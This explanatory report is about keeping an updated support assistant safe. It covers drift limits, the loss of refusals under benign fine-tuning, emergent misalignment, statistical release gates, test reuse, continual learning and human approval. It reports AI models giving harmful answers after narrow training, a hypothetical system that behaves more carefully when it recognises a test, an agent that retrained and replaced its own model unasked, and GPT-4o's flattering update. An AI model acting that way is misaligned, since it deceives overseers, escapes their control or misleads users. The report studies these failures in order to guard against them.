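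Suppose the assistant approves 10% of requests for late returns, and the team allows each weekly update a divergence of 0.02 on such requests. If the team measures each update only against the previous week's version, the ten-point limits add up. After ten updates they allow a shift of 100 points, which is no limit at all. This can really happen if every update uses its whole allowance in the same direction:

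| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late returns approved | 10% | 16% | 24% | 33% | 53% | 72% | 94% |

Each of these updates passes its check. But the last version is 1.95 nats from the first, nearly 100 times the weekly allowance, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance.

The team can prevent this by measuring every update against the version it originally tested. Approvals could then never exceed 16%, however many updates followed. But the penalty alone does not guarantee that cap, because β only sets the penalty's weight, and a large enough reward will outweigh it. The team also has to measure each candidate's divergence and reject any candidate that exceeds the divergence limit.

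A fixed reference eventually blocks changes that the shop wants. For example, raising approvals of late returns from 10% to 90% would take a divergence of 1.76 nats. To allow such a change, the team should deliberately choose a new reference after testing that version in full, and record how far it is from the original. If the reference moved automatically with every release, the team would again be measuring each version against its predecessor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar rule for systems that learn continuously, under which a system that drifts too far from its evaluated version is automatically evaluated again.

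An average over all conversations can also hide a large change in a few. Suppose 50 of the week's 50,000 conversations contain a harmful request, and the share the assistant refuses falls from 99% to 10%. The divergence on those requests is about 3.8 nats, but the average over all conversations is only 0.004. The team therefore needs a separate limit on how much refusals can change, and it must measure this on harmful requests, which may be missing from its training data.

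### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even without harmful training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a common collection of everyday instructions and helpful answers, then sent it 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that got an answer with the worst possible harm score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another everyday collection, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. In further tests with Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have undone the models' safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with refusing.

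Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Training on general instructions caused most of the increase. Training on maths problems or medical exam questions had very little effect, except that maths problems made one model considerably more compliant.

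*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on a collection of maths problems, although the same collection left the model's refusals intact in Cao and colleagues' tests. The two studies trained and tested the model differently, so a team shouldn't assume that training on a narrow task is safe. A shop's successful support conversations probably resemble the riskier kind of data anyway, because they contain varied requests that the assistant mostly fulfils.

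Smaller adapters and fewer training steps only partly protect a model's refusals of harmful requests. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on general instructions, the versions trained with LoRA complied with 23% to 59% of harmful requests, compared with 41% to 84% after full fine-tuning. In LoRA runs that weakened refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 percentage points over 200 steps, with nine of those points in the first 25 steps. Runs that differed only in their random starting conditions typically varied by five points, and by as much as 26. A good result from one update is therefore weak evidence about the next, even with the same settings.

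The fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version. At the last position before the answer, however, the activity for harmful requests had become more like that for harmless ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose but recoverable. The classifier results show that the models' activity contains information about harmfulness, but not whether the models use it.

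### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on code with security flaws led it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's answers included telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from weaker refusals because the model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational material.

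Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. Models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers often misbehaved in different ways, so a single score may not show what an update has changed.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that emergent misalignment fades with distance from the training data. The closer a test question was to the training prompts in the original model's internal activity, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be (average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm). Writing the same bad content as code instead of advice reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also describes the effect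 as brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this apparent recovery was largely an artefact of differences in response length.

This suggests that dishonest support replies would do more harm in the shop's other support chats than in unrelated uses. However, the standard experiments train only on bad answers, and most of the shop's lessons would be good. So the risk to the shop is probably much smaller, but these experiments do not measure it.

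Gentler training does not reliably prevent emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite demonstrations in which a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, was enough to cause it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

A KL penalty works better, but it suppresses the intended lesson along with its side effects. When Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad legal, medical and security advice, it gave misaligned answers to between 20% and 26% of general questions. The penalty cut this to about 2%, but the model also learned less of the bad advice, which was the intended lesson in this experiment. The share of bad answers to legal questions, for example, fell from 22.7% to 8.7%.

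### Replaying old and safety examples

Replay means mixing older material into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows why this helps, using a simple mathematical model that can produce both an old and a new behaviour. If the model trains by imitation on new examples only, its best fit gives the old behaviour a probability of zero, because any probability left there would make the new examples less likely. If a fifth of the examples show the old behaviour, the best fit gives it a probability of one fifth. A real language model can give different answers to different requests, so it need not forget the old behaviour as completely.

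Qi and colleagues found that adding refusals to everyday training data reduced harmful answers, but not to their original rate. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised the share of answers rated most harmful from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples of this kind lowered the share to 21.8%, and adding 500 lowered it to 19.7%, but with 1,000 it was 22.1%.

The choice of examples may matter more than their number. Kaczér and colleagues deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, then selected the harmless conversations whose answers a normal model predicted better than the misaligned ones by the largest margin. They left out refusals, because including many of them made the trained model's answers less coherent. Adding 5% of such examples reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average. The model could also still learn the arithmetic with swapped symbols, which the KL penalty had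 prevented. Each of these results comes from a single run.

Replay protects only what the team thinks to include, and old examples go out of date, so the team has to check them whenever a policy changes. To update them, the team can keep the old requests, show the original model the current policy, and have it write new answers. Kaczér and colleagues found that models trained with answers written by the original model were less prone to incoherence than models trained with a random selection of existing answers.

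### Why on-policy training tends to forget less

Suppose the assistant responds to complaints about damaged parcels by offering a replacement 60% of the time, offering a refund 30% of the time and wrongly refusing 10% of the time. Replacements and refunds are both acceptable. If training reinforces only the assistant's own acceptable replies, in their existing proportions, the split becomes 67% replacements and 33% refunds, a divergence of 0.105 nats from the original. If an employee writes the examples and always offers a refund, the assistant learns to do the same, and the divergence is 1.20 nats. Both methods eliminate the wrongful refusals, but the employee's examples also eliminate replacements, which were acceptable.

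*RL's Razor* proves that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the distribution that diverges least from the original model, among all those that are always correct. Its experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on maths, science questions and tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter language model and dozens of settings for each method. With reinforcement learning, which had no KL penalty, the model's older abilities hardly changed as it improved at the new task, whereas fine-tuning on outside examples weakened them, most sharply when the new task was maths.

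Two further tests suggest that the data is the reason. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, and never penalised wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the original model's answers. The link between divergence and forgetting was looser for language models, though, with divergence explaining 71% of the variation, compared with 96% for images.

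*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a simplified setting, this difference appeared when the original model had several typical kinds of answer. When it had only one, supervised fine-tuning could cause less forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues, the main critics, argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from choosing settings only for the new task. In one comparison from *Retaining by Doing*, gentler supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no loss of older abilities. With settings chosen for both gain and retention, supervised fine-tuning was also competitive with self-distillation, an on-policy method, on science and tool use. Self-distillation did better on the bar exam questions, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, while fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.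 It also worked well across a wider range of learning rates. Poor settings explain the results in *RL's Razor* less convincingly, because that paper compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, question the explanation instead. In their experiment, reinforcement learning preserved more old abilities than supervised fine-tuning, even though it moved the model's answers further from the original's. However, they measured this divergence on the old tasks, whereas *RL's Razor* measured it on the new one. They also studied only one small model and applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, so their result casts doubt on the explanation but doesn't refute it.

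On-policy data therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but it isn't necessary. A shop that has only examples from its employees can still train on them if it keeps the learning rate low and tests the model's older abilities. On-policy training also doesn't correct a faulty reward.

### When the lessons are bad

Kongsilp's small models, which improved and then declined when they judged their own work, already had several of these limits. Training could change only a rank-8 adapter in the top eight layers, and it ran for at most 40 steps a night. It also replayed the 150 most recent training examples each night. This protected the models from forgetting those examples, but many of them were failures that the models had accepted.

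The stricter designs that Kongsilp tried did not stop the decline either. Halving the learning rate every four days limits both the size of each step and the total amount of training, which can never exceed the equivalent of eight days at the original rate (4 + 2 + 1 and so on). That was still enough for bad lessons to do harm. Freezing older adapters protects less than it seems to, because each new adapter adds a change to the same layers and can override what the frozen ones learned.

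A tight limit on how far the models could move from their starting version might have prevented the worst declines, but it would probably have blocked the early gains too, because both were mostly changes in how often the models pressed "Buy Now".

Limits can still give a team time to notice bad lessons. The shop's CUSUM takes about ten days to detect a rise in failures from 10% to 12%. Before the alarm, about ten more updates could build on the same bad lessons if the shop trained every night, but only one or two if it trained once a week.

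## Testing an updated model before release

A model can stay within every limit on its training and still be worse than the version it replaces. Suppose the shop has trained an adapter on partial refunds, and the candidate's other answers have hardly changed. The team still has to find out whether the candidate handles partial refunds better, and whether it now mishandles anything else. A release gate settles both before customers get the candidate. The team sets the pass marks before it sees any results:

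| Part of the gate | Pass mark for the shop's candidate |
|---|---|
| Target task | Significantly more partial refunds right than the current version |
| Old abilities | At most one percentage point worse across all requests |
| Safety | No leaked addresses in 3,000 trials, and no fall in refusals of harmful requests |
| Subgroups | At most three points worse in any major topic or language |
| Recorded traffic | No new kind of failure in replayed conversations |

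*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends a separate threshold for each category of risk instead of one overall score, so a good result in one category cannot make up for a bad one in another. It is written for companies that rent a model from a supplier, who may change it at any time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of regression tests, which check that old abilities still work, whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or much of the document collection changes.

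There is little published evidence on how well such gates work. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that, across more than 20 internal releases over four weeks, no version that passed the gate later needed a rollback. But the paper used the gate's own criteria to define what counted as a problem.

Tests of the target task must include cases that depend on the change. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied repairs that language models made to programs after the software those programs relied on had changed. A pre-release check that used typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that tested the documented change cut this to 6.5%. For the shop's new returns period, one order from 31 May and one from 1 June would test the change better than a hundred ordinary requests.

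Averages can also hide what an update has broken. A negative flip is a request that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. For example, when the open model Qwen went from version 2.5 to 3, its answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale to the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined updates in four families of models. On one programming test, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems studied, and each update broke between 10 and 17 of those. Sheng and Lu tested signals that might predict the flips, such as the new model's confidence or the divergence between the two versions' outputs, but none was best for every task and update. A team therefore has to run both versions on the same requests and read the answers that flipped. In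 *AgentDevel* (2026), the release decision depends only on how many cases a candidate version breaks and how many it fixes.

### Showing that nothing got worse

A test on a small sample can easily miss a real fall in performance, so finding no significant fall is not enough to justify releasing a candidate. Suppose the current version succeeds on 450 of 500 requests and the candidate on 438 of another 500. The fall of 2.4 percentage points is not significant at the 5% level, but the true fall could be as large as 5.7 points.

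A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the candidate. The team first chooses a margin, the largest loss it will accept, here one percentage point. The test starts from the assumption that the candidate is worse by at least that much, and the candidate passes only if the data contradict this:

(candidate's success rate − current success rate) − 1.645 × standard error > −0.01

The standard error is the typical chance variation in the difference. Suppose the team accepts a 5% chance of passing a candidate that is a full point worse. It also wants an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the current version, which succeeds 90% of the time. The number of cases for each version is then

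n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 11,100

With samples of this size, the candidate passes if its measured success rate is no more than about 0.34 points below the current version's. Specialists would need to mark 22,200 replies, which would cost about $74,000, nearly four times as much as the training.

Running both versions on the same requests is much cheaper, because requests that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the comparison. The formula becomes

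n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / 0.01²

where d is the share of requests on which only one version succeeds. If d is 4%, the team needs about 2,500 requests. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, d would be 18% and the formula would give 11,100 again.

The shop can save more by using conversations that its specialists have already audited, because they then have to mark only the candidate's replies. This costs about $8,200. With the other costs assumed earlier, the payback time for a two-point improvement lengthens from nearly eight weeks to nearly nine. The candidate must not have been trained on any of those conversations. The specialists should also re-mark some old replies, as they do after an alarm, but without knowing which version wrote them.

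An overall margin of one point does not protect small groups. The candidate might still pass even if the failure rate doubled for the shop's Spanish-speaking customers. Testing each group to within one point would take 2,500 requests per group. A margin of three points would take about 275 per group.

Adding groups makes it harder for a good candidate to pass. If each of ten tests has an 80% chance of passing a candidate that is exactly as good as the current version, that candidate passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising the sample to about 600 requests per group brings the chance of passing all ten back to 80%, but marking 6,000 replies costs as much as a retraining. The team should therefore test only the groups it has reason to worry about. Extra groups don't make it easier for a harmful candidate to pass, because a candidate that is three points worse in one group still has to pass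 that group's test.

### Harms too rare to see in a test

A one-point margin is far too loose for serious harms. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if the assistant leaks no addresses in 3,000 trials, the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.1%. At 50,000 conversations a week, that could still mean 50 leaks a week. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a leak.

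The trials also have to be independent. A set of 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 attacks is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. If the grader misses a fifth of leaks, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

A team can estimate the rate of a harm more precisely by testing the situations where it can occur. Suppose the assistant can leak an address only when someone asks about another person's order, which happens in 1% of conversations. If 3,000 tests of such requests produce no leaks, the estimated overall rate is at most 0.001%, or one leak every two weeks. This estimate is wrong if leaks also occur in a situation the team has not thought of.

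One confirmed leak should block the release until engineers have found and fixed its cause. Repeating the test is not enough, because a candidate that leaks on average once in 3,000 conversations has a 37% chance of passing a 3,000-conversation test, and a 75% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Test writers tend to choose difficult or alarming cases, so their tests are a poor guide to how often a model will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI instead takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. It then searches these replies for new kinds of failure and counts the known ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this on four GPT-5 series models, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions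 before looking at real use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when a type of misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Unlike in traditional tests, models suspected they were being tested about as often during replay as in real use.

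Replay works best for single replies. In a longer conversation, the customer's next recorded message responds to what the old version wrote, and may make no sense after the candidate's reply. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in self-driving cars. The study updated two planners, which choose a car's path, on recorded drives. When one planner's chosen paths were compared with the recorded ones, the updated version looked better than the deployed one in 6 of 12 runs. In simulations where the planner's choices determined what happened next, the updated version did worse in all 12. In one of those runs, the update fixed 4 scenarios that the deployed planner had failed, but broke 19 of the 32 it had passed.

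A standard measure of forgetting missed this loss. For each type of scenario, it compared the final version with the version that had just trained on that type, which was often already worse than the deployed planner. A release gate should compare the updated model with the deployed version.

Replay is harder when the model uses tools. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a form of replay that gives the candidate model the tool results recorded the first time. But if the candidate looks up a different order, there is no recorded result to give it. The shop would need a copy of its order system from the day of the original conversation. Replay also leaves out anything that was never recorded, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. For the shop, that includes questions about products it has not sold yet. Simulated customers, who can react to the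 candidate's replies, fill some of these gaps.

### Bio-creep

If a release test allows a small loss each time, the losses can add up over many updates. If each of twenty updates is half a percentage point worse than the one before, the success rate falls from 90% to 80%, and failures cost the shop an extra $20,000 a week. A candidate that is half a point worse passes the shop's one-point test about a third of the time, so a team that tried 60 such candidates would release about 20.

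Medical researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already proposed letting manufacturers release updates under a plan the agency had approved in advance.

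In two simulations, a manufacturer kept proposing new versions of a diagnostic model. Each version had a sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and a specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one of these and lowered the other by no more than five points. In the first simulation, each proposal raised one measure by 1.25 points and lowered the other by 2.5. The measure that improved switched with each proposal, so both slowly declined. In the second, the proposals improved for a while, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement.

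| Policy | Version the candidate must match | Final sensitivity, steady decline (78.8% at first) | Final sensitivity, rises and falls (69.7% at first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | The last one approved | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC (bad approval count) | Every one approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | Every one approved so far, with more room for error after a proven improvement | 77.7% | 79.9% |

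Reset led to bio-creep. Baseline prevented it in the first simulation, but in the second it let the manufacturer discard improvements, because a version could be much worse than its predecessor and still match the original. BAC and BABR avoided both problems, but their caution can lower average performance when updates are good. In a simulation where every proposal was four points better than the approved version, BAC ended at about the same level as Baseline but averaged 75.3% during the simulation, compared with 77.9% for Baseline.

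The guarantees for BAC and BABR hold only if the patients and the data stay much the same. When the ranking of two versions kept changing over time, BAC approved updates that looked better only when they were tested. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem.

The shop can apply the same idea more simply by testing each candidate against both the current version and the best earlier one, using the same recent requests and up-to-date documents. A version becomes the new "best" only after it performs better in a separate test. This keeps the total permitted loss at one point, however many updates follow.

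### Reusing the test cases

Reusing a test also makes its scores less reliable. Suppose the team tries ten candidates on the same 2,500 requests, and all ten are exactly as good as the current version. The highest-scoring one will typically look about 0.6 points better by chance. If engineers then correct its failures one by one, its next score will rise further, even if the assistant is no better with other requests.

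Developers can exploit a release test even if it reports only pass or fail. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a group that included several FDA researchers, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to an already perfect model, all of which made it worse. Each change was tested on the same 100 cases at the 10% significance level, and the developer learned only whether it had passed. When the developer kept changing the model in whichever direction had last passed, the test approved at least one inferior version in 75% of runs. Procedures that corrected for the repeated tests kept this rate to 10%.

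The simplest protection is to rotate the test cases. The team withholds a set until the candidate is final, uses it once, and then gives it to the engineers for development. The specialists' audits supply 1,400 new conversations a week, or 14,000 in a ten-week cycle, so the shop never has to reuse a test. More frequent updates would leave fewer new conversations for each test. A weekly update would have 1,400, enough to support a margin of only about 1.3 points, and a nightly update would have 200, which would widen the margin to 3.5 points.

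Teams with fewer labelled cases can instead repeatedly split one pool of cases into a part for scoring and a held-out part, as in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced another option, Thresholdout, which adds noise to its answers about the held-out data and stops answering once a budget runs out.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, offer a guarantee for a test set that a team uses again and again. With their method, REUSE, the chance that every released version is a real improvement on the one before is at least 1 − α, where the team chooses α. It works as follows:

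1. Developers never see the test cases, the scores or the failures. After each round they learn only which candidate passed, if any.
2. The team runs the candidate and the current version on the same cases and counts those on which only one of them succeeds. A candidate that is no better should win at most half of these on average, like a fair coin.
3. The candidate passes if a fair coin would produce that many wins with a probability of at most δ.

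Because developers learn so little, the team can count every history that could have shaped the next candidate. After four rounds with two releases, for example, there are six possible orders of passes and failures. The method divides α among all of them. With one candidate per round, this gives

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

where t is the round, p is the number of earlier releases, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways those releases could have fallen among the earlier rounds. If α is 5%, δ is 1.25% in the first round and 0.0023% in the fifth round after two releases. If the two versions differ on 55 cases, the candidate has to win 37 of them in the first round and 43 in the fifth, whereas a single ordinary test at the 5% level would require 35. The full method is slightly stricter, because it sets aside part of δ to certify the total improvement.

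Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a model that predicts types of forest cover, with a language model proposing changes for 200 rounds. Over 30 runs with 2,000 test cases, always releasing the candidate with the largest measured gain produced 75 false improvements, nearly a fifth of all releases, while REUSE produced none. But the two methods' final models were equally good, about seven points better than the original, so the false improvements did little lasting harm. A drawback for the shop is that REUSE passes only improvements, so it would almost always reject an update that cuts costs or removes private data without raising the success rate.

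When a release gate has many parts, feedback is harder to limit because engineers will want to see every result. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) reports deliberate attacks on four collections of language-model tests. An attacker who saw the overall score only when it set a new record ranked first on the reused cases, but not on fresh ones, in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the attacker saw task-by-task results for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. The paper leaves open how often this happens in ordinary development, and earlier studies of reused tests found little overfitting.

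### When the system keeps learning after the test

All of these tests assume that customers will get the version that the team tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this stops being true once a system learns in use, and describes how its imaginary CodeBot could change without anyone attacking it. CodeBot might pick up hacking techniques from security researchers with legitimate questions. It might learn that people who object to a refusal are usually honest, and so refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise the style of a test and behave more carefully there than elsewhere. Testing more often would not fully solve this, because a system that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests.

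Developers now do their safety training and testing near the end, after most other training. If a system keeps learning after release, what it learns can undo the safety training and make the tests out of date. Developers would find it hard to reproduce months of memories before release, because each memory depends on what the system did earlier. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that developers cannot run a full set of tests after every step when a system learns separately for each user. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out that many methods of alignment, or making a model behave as intended, also assume a fixed base model.

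Releasing frozen versions periodically is the most complete solution to the problem of testing a model that keeps learning. A copy of the model learns while customers use a fixed version that has passed the release tests, as with Cursor's Composer. Customers wait longer for improvements, and the team also has to freeze the assistant's shared notes, or the system will keep changing through its memory.

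Another reply is to keep updates readable and bounded. Written notes are readable, although nobody can foresee every way thousands of them might combine. Because weights aren't readable, the team has to limit how far updates to them move the model's answers. But such a limit gives little protection against rare harms. A divergence of only 0.02 nats allows a harm to rise from 0.1% of replies to about 1.2%, so a candidate well within its limit still needs a new safety test.

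The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests checking after every batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are intact. This could take fewer resources than trying thousands of prompts, but the Initiative acknowledges that the tools do not exist yet. Such checks might also miss some failures. For example, checking whether Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests would have missed the loss of refusals.

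Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes, as well as how it behaves on release day. Evaluators would run it through long simulated histories with both ordinary and hostile users, pausing the learning at intervals to measure its abilities and behaviour. The histories need to be long because Kongsilp's self-judging models would have passed a one-week test just before they declined. Evaluators also need many histories because, by the rule of three, 30 histories without a collapse are still consistent with a collapse rate of up to about 10%. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, including some that real users bring about but the simulations never reach.

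The simulated histories could also train a monitor to forecast how a deployed system will change and how uncertain each forecast is. This would fail if small differences in experience grew into large differences in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard whether that happens as an open question that experiments on today's systems could answer. Sheng and Lu could not find a reliable sign of which answers an update had broken, even with access to both versions, so forecasting a version that does not exist yet will probably be hard. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also want developers to build systems that are easier to predict, for example with update rules that shrink early differences and circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning.

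### Matching the tests to the change

A full safety evaluation cannot fit into an update cycle of a few hours. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside organisations spent thousands of hours red-teaming Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or trying to provoke harmful behaviour, before Anthropic released them in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Completing even 2,000 hours of testing within Composer's five-hour cycle would take 400 testers for every version. Red-teaming is also only part of a full evaluation. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview also covers cybersecurity skills, alignment and model welfare. Anthropic decided not to make that model generally available because its capabilities had increased so much.

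Most updates don't need all this. The shop could sort its changes into four tiers:

| Change | Example | Tests before release | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact in a document | The new returns period | Cases on either side of the rule, and the 300 stored requests | Under an hour |
| Instructions or tools | A refund calculator | The same, plus automated replay and tests of refusals | About a day |
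| Adapter or weights | Training on partial refunds | The full gate, with replies marked by specialists | Two to three weeks |
| New base model, new powers or learning in use | Letting the assistant issue refunds without approval | The full gate, outside red-teaming and, if it learns in use, simulated histories | A month or more |

The audits determine how long the third tier takes. Specialists normally mark 200 replies a day, so marking 2,500 takes about 12 days, and the subgroup tests add to that. A person decides on the results in every tier, and the largest changes may also need a new legal assessment.

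The length of an edit does not reliably indicate its tier, as Anthropic found when it added one instruction to Claude Code. If the first tests show a larger change in behaviour than the team expected, the candidate should move up a tier. Small changes also add up, so the team should run the full gate after every ten, or sooner if the assistant has drifted too far from the last version that passed it. A company that updates its model every five hours could run the automated tests on each version and the full gate once a month, but most of its users would then be using versions that had passed only the automated tests.

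## Human approval, staged release and rollback

The release gate covers only what the team thought to test, so someone still has to decide whether customers should get a candidate that passes. But approving every change by hand would use up the attention that risky changes need. The shop's stock levels, for example, change every few minutes, and nobody can usefully approve each new figure.

### Which changes need a person

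Some changes can go out automatically if they stay within limits that a person has set in advance:

| Automatic change | Limit |
|---|---|
| New prices, stock levels and delivery dates | The data come from the shop's own systems and fall within a plausible range |
| A preference that a customer states | The assistant saves it only in that customer's notes |
| A larger share of customers for a candidate, up to 10% | The candidate has completed the previous stage without breaking a stopping rule |
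| A pause in learning, or a rollback | The earlier version passed the full gate, and the team has rehearsed the return to it |

Software can roll back a release at three in the morning, and a false alarm usually costs only the temporary loss of some improvements.

All other changes to documents, prompts, tools and weights need a person's decision. At one release every five hours, that would mean about 34 decisions a week. A company working at that speed could instead have a person approve a training recipe for a month, including its feedback sources, its reward and its limits on drift. Software could then release each version that the recipe produced, provided the version passed the automated tests. Some changes should always go back to a person:

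| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| A new feedback source or reward weight | It affects what every later version learns |
| A moved reference model | Measured drift falls to zero, although the model is as far from the original as before |
| A failed or missing test | Nobody knows whether the candidate is safe in that respect |
| A new user group | The test results come from other people |
| A change to these rules | One automatic change could otherwise permit the next |

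A missing test result should count as a failure. If a privacy test crashes the evening before a release, the team should either run it again or ask someone other than the engineer who built the candidate to accept the risk in writing.

### Who can start an update

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a 2026 experiment in which an AI agent retrained and replaced its own model without anyone asking it to. This is a good reason to restrict who can start and release an update. The shop's assistant and any coding agent that maintains it can propose changes, but neither should hold the passwords or keys needed to train the model or send a new version to customers.

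One employee starts the training and another approves the release. The release software then checks that each file's fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the file does, matches that of the file the approver saw. This prevents anyone from swapping the files after approval. Pausing or rolling back should be easier than releasing, so the engineer on call should be able to do either without a second person's approval.

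OpenAI also divides these roles for its most dangerous capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders who make these decisions are also responsible for the company's commercial results.

### What the approver needs to see

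A page of passed tests gives an approver little to question. For the partial-refund adapter, the approver should also have:

- a list of everything that differs from the current version and from the last version that passed the full gate, including the training data and reward
- every test result beside its pass mark, with failed, missing and waived tests at the top
- the replies that went from right to wrong, and a random sample of ordinary conversations
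- testers' objections in their own words
- the stopping rules, the version to return to, and the time the last rehearsal took.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further for the largest models. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence about how risky something is, like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration. The shop needs only a page or two, but even at that length, explaining why the evidence is sufficient can expose a gap that a list of scores would not show.

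Even a well-informed approver can slip into approving everything. Suppose one in 50 candidates that pass the shop's gate is harmful, and a reviewer considers one a week. Someone who approves them all will be right 98% of the time and make about one mistake a year. For most of that year, their record will look the same as a careful reviewer's. Each uneventful approval also makes it seem less necessary to read the next candidate closely. Reviewers may also be reluctant to reject a candidate that colleagues have spent weeks on.

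The team can test the reviewer by occasionally submitting a candidate with a known fault, using a copy of the release system that cannot reach customers. If the reviewer catches all 11 of 11 planted faults, the team can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least three quarters of faults of that kind. This takes almost a year at one planted fault a month, but a team that wants an earlier answer can start with its own past faulty candidates.

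### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

There is little published evidence on how well people review whole model updates, and the best-documented case is a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

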